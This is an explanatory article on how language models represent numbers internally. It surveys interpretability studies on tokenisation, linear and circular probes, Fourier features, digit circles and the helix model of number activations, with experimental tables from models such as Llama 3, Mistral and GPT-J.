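# How language models internally represent numbers, dates and quantities

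## How do numbers enter a language model, and how are they studied?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It computes entirely with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and unlike an ordinary computer program, it has no variable that stores a quantity. When a text contains 375, a date or a weight in kilograms, the model works with the vectors that training has produced for those pieces of text. Researchers who study number representations try to find out what these vectors contain and how the model calculates with them.

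This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One of its main tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity from a model's vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of probes to 2016–2019, when researchers mostly looked for linguistic structure. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Eric Wallace and colleagues used probes to study numbers in word embeddings, the vectors that a language system assigns to words. Later studies examined the layers inside large models.

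Such studies need access to a model's internal vectors, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters that answer immediately, without written reasoning. Today's strongest systems are mostly closed and can write out long calculations, so these findings may not apply to them.

### From text to a predicted token

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave prompts such as "375 + 0 =" to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, pieces that the model treats as single units. The Llama 3 tokeniser has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 375 is one token. The tokenisers of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, three other families of open models, split 375 into three tokens, 3, 7 and 5.

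Each token has an embedding, a vector of learned values that the model looks up in a table. In Llama 3 8B, each embedding has several thousand values. Any order among the embeddings, such as 375 being next to 376, comes from training rather than from the lookup.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. In Mistral 7B, attention heads have to bring the 3 and the 7 to the position of the 5 before any single vector can represent 375. Levy and Geva could not read numbers well in the first three layers, where this gathering happens. The MLP consists of many neurons, each of which computes one value from the vector and adds a fixed direction to the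 residual stream in proportion to that value. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here the equals sign, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ideally, 375 gets the highest probability. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token, so a model that splits numbers into single digits needs three passes to write 375.

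### What the tokeniser makes easy or hard

Early tokenisers had no special rules for numbers. GPT-3 used byte pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe the result as haphazard, since 710 might get its own token and 711 might not. Developers then either gave every number of up to three digits its own token (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later Llama 3) or split numbers into single digits (PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral).

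Multi-digit tokens save computation by making inputs and outputs shorter. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) offers this as the reason popular models keep them, although in its own experiments models needed less data to learn with single-digit tokens.

Single-digit tokens should be easier to learn, and the reason is clearest in what the model has to output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the sum 347 + 231 = 578 as an example. A model with a single token for 578 must work out all three digits in one forward pass, and if it predicts 568 instead, the training signal does not identify the tens digit as the error. A model that outputs one digit at a time first has to produce only the 5, then the 7 with the 5 already in its context, and then the 8. It makes three choices among ten options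 each, instead of one choice among a thousand.

To separate the effects of input and output, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer models from scratch on three-digit sums. Some models took in whole numbers and wrote digits, and others did the reverse. The researchers put the digits in reverse order, units first, to make carries easier to handle. Whatever the input scheme, models that wrote digits learned fast, while models that wrote whole numbers often failed to converge. Whole-number output made learning harder but not impossible, since the five best checkpoints with digit input and whole-number output averaged 98.9% accuracy.

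Normal writing order poses a particular difficulty for digit models because they must produce the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from digits further right. The model therefore has to look ahead, although training at that step rewards only the current digit. When Baeumel and colleagues switched to normal order, a probe at the equals sign could read the second result digit in 29% of cases in the pure digit models, compared with 11% (about chance) before the switch.

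The Llama 3 tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025), a project that builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, points out. For numbers of more than three digits, the model therefore needs the number's length to determine the value of any token but the last. For example, 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and the token 830 stands for 8.3 million, but in 83020 the same token stands for 83 thousand. Singh and Strouse avoided this problem by adding commas, as in 8,302,080, so that the groups match place value. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some newer models also do at least as well with commas as with plain digits, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly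 with formatted numbers.

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and 83 of them compared models across the two schemes without mentioning the difference.

### Reading activations

The simplest probe is linear. It estimates the number as w·h + b, where h is an activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b during training to make the estimates as accurate as possible, then test the probe on numbers left out of training. An estimate of 371 for 375 would be close enough to show the number's approximate size, but not accurate enough for exact arithmetic.

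A circular probe has two outputs, which give the coordinates of a point in the plane. For a decimal digit t, the target is the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle and 9 is next to 0. The tens digit of 375 is 7, so its target is at 252 degrees, or about (−0.31, −0.95). Dividing the angle of the probe's output point by 36 gives the digit.

Unlike a probe, principal component analysis does not require researchers to choose a property to look for. It finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and plotting the top two gives a flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. Levy and Geva plotted the numbers 0 to 999 this way in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B and saw two half circles, one of them made up of the numbers below 100. In a later layer, a circle for the tens digit appeared after they averaged all numbers with the same tens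 digit, which cancelled the larger differences between hundreds. Such a plot shows the largest variation, which may not be the variation the model uses.

A Fourier transform looks for repetition. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, put the embeddings e(0), e(1), … e(999) in order and compute, for each frequency ν,

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with N = 1000.

A large value at ν = 1/10 means that the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. If one coordinate were +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, all its strength would be at ν = 1/2, a period of 2. Periodic features are built from patterns like these. Each feature is a pair of directions in which a number appears as a point on a circle, and the point's position repeats every T numbers.

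A spike at period 10 in the Fourier transform of number embeddings does not guarantee that a linear classifier can read a number's last digit from them. Fu and colleagues prove this with an artificial one-dimensional embedding, e(n) = 5·(last digit of n) + B·(n with its last digit removed). The spike has the same height for B = 0.03 and B = 31. With B = 0.03, the number 375 maps to 26.11, every other number ending in 5 maps to between 25 and 28, and a linear classifier can tell the ten last digits apart almost perfectly. With B = 31, the number 375 maps to 1172, numbers with different last digits are interleaved along the whole line, and no linear classifier can beat guessing by more than 0.9 percentage points.

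A sparse autoencoder, a more general search tool, is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Ideally, it would rebuild the activation for 375 from, say, a direction for three-digit numbers and another for numbers ending in 5. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. However, each dictionary entry is a single direction and a circle needs two, so a researcher may have to piece a circle together from several entries.

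### Changing activations

A causal intervention changes an activation while the model runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. In patching, the activation is replaced with one saved from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "412 + 0 =" and save the activation at 412 in some layer, then run it on "375 + 0 =" with the saved activation in place of the one at 375. If the answer becomes 412, later layers took the number from that position in that layer. The experiment locates the information but does not show which part of the activation vector holds it.

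*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an ablation method in which researchers find a direction with a linear probe, delete it from the activations and measure how far performance falls. If the model relies on the two directions of the tens-digit circle, deleting them should cause errors in the 7 of 375 but not in the 3 or the 5.

Steering moves an activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen curve. Levy and Geva rotated the representation of the tens digit in 375 by half a circle, from 7 to 2, which should make the model answer 325. They also had to multiply the rotated component by 19 to have an effect, and even then the model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) needed a factor of 10 for a similar experiment and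 suggested that the features they steered may not fully override the rest of the computation. Changes this large take the model well outside its normal range, so steering results are more trustworthy when the change is small.

Distributed alignment search is a refined form of patching, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. It starts from a hypothesis about the variables in a computation and looks for a subspace, a small set of directions, that holds one of them. Feucht and colleagues use it on questions about months. Suppose that some subspace holds the starting month. Replacing only that part of the activation for "two months after April" with the corresponding part from "six months after October" should then make the model answer December, two months after October. In symbols,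 the new activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ comes from the April question, h₂ from the October question, and the columns of R are the directions of the subspace. The search adjusts R, with the model itself frozen, until as many replacements as possible have the predicted effect. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share that do.

A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows why researchers have to search for the directions. It has two inputs and two neurons, and outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, because the weights rotate them by 20 degrees. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) leaves the output "false", although the swap should have made both inputs true. If researchers rotate the pair of values back by 20 degrees before the swap, the output changes to "true"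 as it should. A researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not keep its inputs separate.

The search can also match an algorithm to a network that has not learned it. On an untrained random network, Geiger and colleagues could not raise the score while the hidden layer was small, but they could once it was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the search can use arbitrarily complicated maps instead of rotations. A high score is informative only because the search is limited to simple maps and the match is tested on new examples.

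### Presence, use and mechanism

These tools support claims of different strength: that information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that we know the steps of the computation.

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a model's representations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and that its accuracy has no connection with how the model produces its own output. Even evidence of presence needs checking, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Researchers can 
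test for this with a control task, in which the probe learns random labels. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy shows little about the model. For probes of numbers, testing on numbers not seen in training serves much the same purpose.

Information that a probe can read from a model's vectors does not always affect the model's output, and probes can miss information that does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' vectors, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer although probes found little. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a result similar to the final-layer one in the language model Qwen3 14B, where directions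 that a researcher could read well often had only a weak effect on the output.

A probe may fail simply because it has the wrong form. In the small models that Baeumel and colleagues trained to read and write whole numbers, circular probes could not find the digits of the result, yet the models answered 85% of the sums correctly and linear probes did find digits. Levy and Geva found that a circular probe that treated the whole number as one position among 2,000 was right less than 1% of the time, while separate probes for each decimal digit recovered about 90% of the numbers. Neighbouring positions on a circle of 2,000 are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a tiny error gives the wrong number.

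Knowing the steps of a computation is harder still, and even a perfect intervention score does not reveal them. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that behaved in every test as if it held the relation between two words, such as "taxi" implying "car". But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model had stored the two words there and had not yet worked out the relation. A full account must cover where the inputs arrive, which components combine them and what each one contributes. Feucht and colleagues come closer to that for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where they trace the sum to 28 neurons in a single layer.

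## Are numbers stored digit by digit?

The open models that researchers have examined mostly store numbers digit by digit. Researchers can read each decimal digit separately from a number's activation and, less reliably, change one digit without changing the others. The same activations also hold information that no single digit carries, such as the number's rough size.

### Errors that follow the digits

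Levy and Geva started from the mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. A model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823, which differ from 833 in one digit, than 831 or 834, which are closer in value. If the model stored the total as a single, slightly noisy quantity, most of its wrong answers should be close to 833.

When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, was so accurate that it had to be tested on sums of 15 numbers, but most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

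Levy and Geva then asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong on 6% of pairs when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If the model compares sizes, it should make the fewest mistakes when the hundreds digit differs, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

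These errors are consistent with digit-by-digit storage but do not prove it. An answer that is off by exactly 10 has the right last digit, but a model could also make this error by dropping a carry, or by computing the last digit exactly and the total only roughly.

### One circle for each digit

To look inside the models, Levy and Geva used circular probes and extended the target from base 10 to any base b, so that a digit t maps to

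[cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)].

They trained a separate probe for each layer and digit position, using the activation at the number's last token. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. A number counted as recovered only if the probes got every digit right.

Varying b tests whether base 10 is special. In base 8, for example, 375 is written 567 (5×64 + 6×8 + 7), so the probe for the middle digit should give 6 on a circle with eight positions. In base 2,000, 375 is a single digit on a single circle. The table gives the share of test numbers recovered, first averaged over layers from the third onwards and then in the best layer.

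| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2,000 | under 1% | 2% | under 1% | 3% |

The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral, because 375 is a single token in Llama, and the token's identity doesn't indicate the digits 3, 7 and 5.

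The table somewhat exaggerates how special base 10 is, because small bases need more digits. Numbers near 2,000 have 11 binary digits, and a probe that got each digit right 85% of the time would recover only about 17% of these numbers. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because they need about as many digits as base 10, and the gap between them and base 10 is still very large.

A model can also hold more than decimal digits even when other bases score low. Base 3 scored only 6% in Llama 3 8B, but Fu and colleagues could read the last base-3 digit (the remainder after division by 3) almost perfectly from that model's embeddings. In DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, they could also read the remainders after division by 7 and 9, with scores of 84 and 92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. None of these remainders can be worked out from a single decimal digit.

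A probe can recover a number without going digit by digit, even though the single circle failed. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that combines many waves of different lengths and scores every value from 0 to 999 at once. The probe had no information about digits, but across the layers of six open models it usually picked the exact number more than 80% of the time.

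The two descriptions overlap. On a circle for the tens digit, 370 to 379 share one point, and 380 is 36 degrees further on. On a smooth circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each number from 370 to 380 is 3.6 degrees past the one before. A probe for the tens digit could work on either circle, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one the model has.

The difference matters for Levy and Geva's explanation of why a model would use digits. If a model stores 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error can turn it into 121. If it stores 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1% error is too small to change any of them into another digit, and the model can correct the number after each operation. This protection requires the representations of different digits to be well separated. On the smooth circle, 379 and 380 are close together, so a small error could still change the tens digit. Separate digits also have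 a drawback, because a mistake in the hundreds digit changes the number by at least 100.

Levy and Geva suggest that models represent numbers in base 10 because their training text constantly requires decimal digits. An experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained small models only on addition, supports this explanation. A model given numbers in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while a model given numbers in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

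### Turning 375 into 325

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by rotating the tens digit half a turn, which should change 375 into 325. Reversing the signs of both coordinates moves the digit from 252 degrees (the position of 7) to 72 degrees (the position of 2).

They made this change in layer 3, multiplying the reversed component by 19, and repeated it for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

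| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers in which the digit changed but ended up one away from its target.

These rates are modest but well above chance, and an exact hit also requires the other two digits to stay the same. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time. When Levy and Geva moved the activation along a straight line instead, they reached the intended number in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore influence individual digits.

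However, 85 to 90% of the attempts missed the exact target despite the 19-fold enlargement, so the experiment does not show that the circles are the model's main source for the digits. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some information leaves the position before layer 3. The experiment also tested only half turns. A 36-degree turn, from 7 to 8, would better test whether the order of the digits around the circle matters.

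Stronger causal evidence comes from later layers, where the model forms the answer to a sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to the sum in one digit position, such as the 7 + 1 in 347 + 231. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and gave the units neurons the values they had in 261 + 512 = 773. If the model handles the units digit separately, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, the intended answer replaced the original one in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, without amplifying the copied values. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were only 15 to 33.5%. The groups of neurons are also large, since about 60% of a layer's neurons belong to one of them, and the main tests avoided carries.

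A model can represent every digit of a number it has read but only some digits of the number it is about to write. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that when Mistral and Gemma are producing the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes read that digit well but read the units digit correctly less than 24% of the time. Llama 3 must write all three digits as one token, and probes can read all of them.

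### Similar numbers and similar strings

If a model stores digits separately, 785 should resemble both 685, which shares two of its digits, and 791, which is closer in value. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found both kinds of similarity in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, then compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

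String edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It is 1 between 785 and 685 and 2 between 785 and 791. The numerical distance is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that the formula also works for 0. Apart from that constant, it equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It depends on ratios because these fitted the ratings better than plain differences did. The numerical distance from 785 is about 0.13 for 685 and 0.008 for 791, so the two measures disagree about which number is closer.

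On average, the two measures together accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone accounted for 61% and edit distance alone for 21%. When the researchers wrote the numbers in the form int(785), which marks an integer in programming, the share for edit distance alone fell to 16%. With str(785), which marks a string of text, it rose to 31% and the share for numerical distance alone fell to 41%, so both kinds of similarity remained under either label.

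The mixture is also present inside Llama 3.1 8B. Marjieh and colleagues trained one linear probe to read the numerical distance between two numbers from an activation, and another to read the edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Part of the 0.39 is unavoidable because the two distances themselves correlate at 0.27. The edit-distance probe separated the two less well, with correlations of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

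To test whether this could cause errors in practice, the researchers described someone who needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has two test tubes, one with 685 and one with 791. The right choice is 791 because it is closer to 785. The researchers generated thousands of such cases, and the wrong option always differed from the target in a single digit.

| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
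|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.4% |

On five-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance. GPT-4o almost always chose correctly, although edit distance clearly influenced its similarity ratings. A model can therefore mix string similarity with numerical similarity when the question is vague and still compare quantities correctly when the task requires it. Marjieh and colleagues tested models from 2024, none of which reason in writing before they answer.

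### Number words, other numerals and longer numbers

Number words partly share the digit circles. Levy and Geva applied their probes, fitted on numerals, unchanged to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. The probes recovered at most 68.6% of the numbers, in layer 14. Štefánik and colleagues fitted their wave probe on nine of the words from "one" to "ten" and tested it on the one left out. In most models, it identified five to eight of the ten words. This suggests that the words have a similar order to the numerals, although ten words is a very small test.

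The evidence on other numeral systems comes from models' answers, not their activations. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested four large models on 336 arithmetic problems written in 20 other scripts, including Devanagari, which is used for Hindi. The models could usually convert the numerals to ordinary digits, with average accuracies from 77% for Llama 3.3 70B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their accuracy on the arithmetic was roughly 66 to 87% lower than with ordinary digits.

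Recognising a digit is therefore not enough for a model to calculate with it. Naming the script in the prompt did not help, but a list matching each unfamiliar digit to its ordinary counterpart helped more than any other change. This may be because the models do not automatically convert these numerals into the form their arithmetic uses, but testing this would require looking at activations. Tokenisation also affects accuracy, which was lower for scripts whose digits take more tokens.

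*ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, 2026) tested 71 models on reading numbers in Eastern Arabic numerals and in the Western numerals used in English. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 99%, depending on the model and the prompt. Štefánik and colleagues studied models trained mainly on English. They leave open whether their findings hold for models centred on Chinese or Japanese, which often group large numbers by ten thousands.

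When a number spans several tokens, the last token's activation has to hold the earlier tokens as well as its own to represent the whole number. Štefánik and colleagues put numbers of two to six tokens into news text and tried to recover every token from the activation at the last position in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (a billion or more in this model) and was close to zero for the token five positions back. The earlier tokens may still be available at their own positions, where attention heads can fetch them, so a model could work with a long number without gathering all its digits in one vector.

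## What are the circles and the helix found in number representations?

In many language models, a number's activation encodes its position on several circles at once. The position on each circle repeats at a fixed interval, such as every 10 or every 100 numbers. The circles and a straight line along which numbers increase together make up the helix, a formula that fits number activations closely. The circles largely coincide with the digit circles that Levy and Geva found.

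### One number on four circles

A periodic feature with period T places the number n at the angle

360° × n/T,

not counting whole turns. For n = 37 and T = 10, this gives 1,332°, or three whole turns plus 252°.

| Period T | Angle of 37 | Angle of 38 | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point as 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | all 50 odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | the 20 numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
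| 10 | 252° | 288° | the 10 numbers ending in 7 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 136.8° | only 37 |

If activations were exact, the circle with period 100 would be enough to identify any number below 100. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. Suppose noise can shift a point on either circle by up to 15°. For the number 37, the period-100 circle then narrows the answer only to between 33 and 41. Digits on the period-10 circle are 36° apart, so the nearest digit after a 15° shift is still 7, and 37 is the only number from 33 to 41 that ends in 7.

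The circles with periods 2 and 5 add no new information, because an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 must end in 7. But they put neighbouring numbers farther apart. The article *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which is very close to 16 and 18 on the period-100 circle but on the opposite side from both on the period-2 circle.

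137 falls at the same point as 37 on all four circles. A model needs either a line or a circle with a longer period to tell the two numbers apart.

### Short waves for the last digit, long waves for the size

Researchers first saw such circles in small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found them in ordinary addition, where circles are a less obvious fit because sums don't wrap around. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it then solved 99.7% of new sums.

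A Fourier transform of the model's number embeddings showed peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each period divides evenly into 10, so a number's position on these circles depends only on its last digit. The same periods appeared in each layer's contributions to the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108.

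To test whether the model used these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either those with periods above about 10.4 or those with shorter periods from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. This matches the example of 37, where the long period gives the approximate size and the short periods give the last digit.

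The embeddings seem to matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on the sums from scratch, and it reached only 54% accuracy. With fixed embeddings from a pre-trained model, it reached 100% in all five runs. Those embeddings may hold other useful information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the waves.

Zhou and colleagues also found periodic outputs in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had only prompted, so the pattern can arise without the fine-tuning they used on GPT-2-XL. Fu and colleagues used linear classifiers to test whether the last digit is readable, which a peak in a Fourier transform does not prove. In models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the classifiers could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

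### The helix formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a line. They describe the activation of a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

With a single period, the shape is an ordinary helix. As the number a increases, the point goes round the circle and also moves along the line. With several periods, each period has its own circle but they all share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix.

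The researchers chose the periods mainly from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After its first layer, the activations for the numbers from 0 up to about 360 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when the researchers included one more number, but later tests showed that period 2 affected the model's output. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Along the direction of greatest variation, the activations changed almost linearly from 0 to 99 but jumped at 100, so the researchers fitted the helix only to numbers below 100.

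With these four periods, B(37) has nine entries:

[37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73].

The matrix C turns the nine entries into a full activation with 4,096 values. To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark compressed the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, used linear regression to fit the nine entries to the compressed activations, and converted the result back to full size. C is the same for every number, so the formula derives everything in the fitted activation for 37 from the value 37.

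### Replacing the real activation with the helix

A close fit does not show that the model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the one for a, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. They did this with the real activation for a and then with several substitutes:

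- the helix
- the circles without the line
- a polynomial with powers of a up to the ninth
- the real activation reduced to its nine strongest principal components.

They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table shows each substitute's effect in its best layer, as a percentage of the real activation's effect.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
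| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than the nine strongest components of that activation. The circles alone have 82%, so the line contributes little. For numbers below 100, the period-100 circle also represents the number's size, which helps explain why the line adds so little.

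The helix does worse on other tasks. For a × 1.5 it has 66% of the full effect, compared with 85% for the nine components. For division by 5 it does no better than the polynomial, so the circles seem to give no advantage there. On the equation, the helix does slightly worse than the nine components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations probably contain structure that the helix does not capture.

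The remainder task is a poor test because a ninth-degree polynomial has 90% of the full effect, even though it can't fit the alternation of odd and even numbers from 0 to 99.

Several checks support the result for addition. The helix still beat the nine components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared, so the formula cannot fit just any data. Deleting the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circles also beat the alternatives in most comparisons.

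Kantamneni and Tegmark, who propose that models add by rotating the circles, suggest that models use circles because a line is not precise enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and got an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

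The circles may be unnecessary for a task that needs only approximate size. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The number activations lay on a curve, but the model mostly used each number's position along a single direction.

### Is a helix the right shape?

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with only a few alternatives. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested more shapes in the same three models, using activations at the equals sign of addition and multiplication problems. They scored several shapes for each of 108 quantities, such as the numbers in the problem, their digits, the carries and the answer. The scores were based on how well each shape predicted the activations, with a penalty for flexibility.

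In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes as the number grows, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. Kumar and colleagues see this as a refinement of the helix. The helix in their comparison had only one period, so the result is not evidence against the helix with four periods.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a circle that seems to represent one quantity in a calculation may really belong to another, because the quantities depend on each other. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. They removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 tests, and they classified the other shapes as inherited from related quantities. Inherited shapes affected the output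 about as often as the others, so the model may well use them, but a researcher could easily mislabel them.

### How digit circles relate to waves

A short calculation shows how closely the digit circle for the tens matches the wave with period 100. Write a two-digit number as n = 10t + u, where t is the tens digit and u the units digit. The digit circle for the tens places n at 36° × t. The wave with period 100 places it at

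3.6° × n = 36° × t + 3.6° × u.

A number's angle on the tens-digit circle differs from its angle on the period-100 wave by 3.6° × u, where u is the units digit. The difference ranges from 0° for numbers ending in 0 to 32.4° for numbers ending in 9. For example, 37 is at 108° on the circle and 133.2° on the wave, a difference of 25.2°. The units-digit circle and the period-10 wave both place a number at 36° × u, so those two angles are always equal.

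This is why a probe for the tens digit can also work on the smooth wave. The probe picks the nearest of ten positions spaced 36° apart, so it reads the digit correctly when the error is under 18°. A linear probe can learn to rotate the whole wave back by 16.2°, which puts every number within 16.2° of its digit's position. Without noise, the probe would then read every tens digit correctly. With noise, the first errors would come at numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are only 1.8° from the cutoff.

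The overlap can also be expressed as a share of variance. The period-100 wave accounts for

(sin 18° / (10 × sin 1.8°))² ≈ 97%

of the variation in the coordinates of the tens-digit circle. The other 3% comes from the steps between one tens digit and the next, such as from 39 to 40, which the smooth wave lacks.

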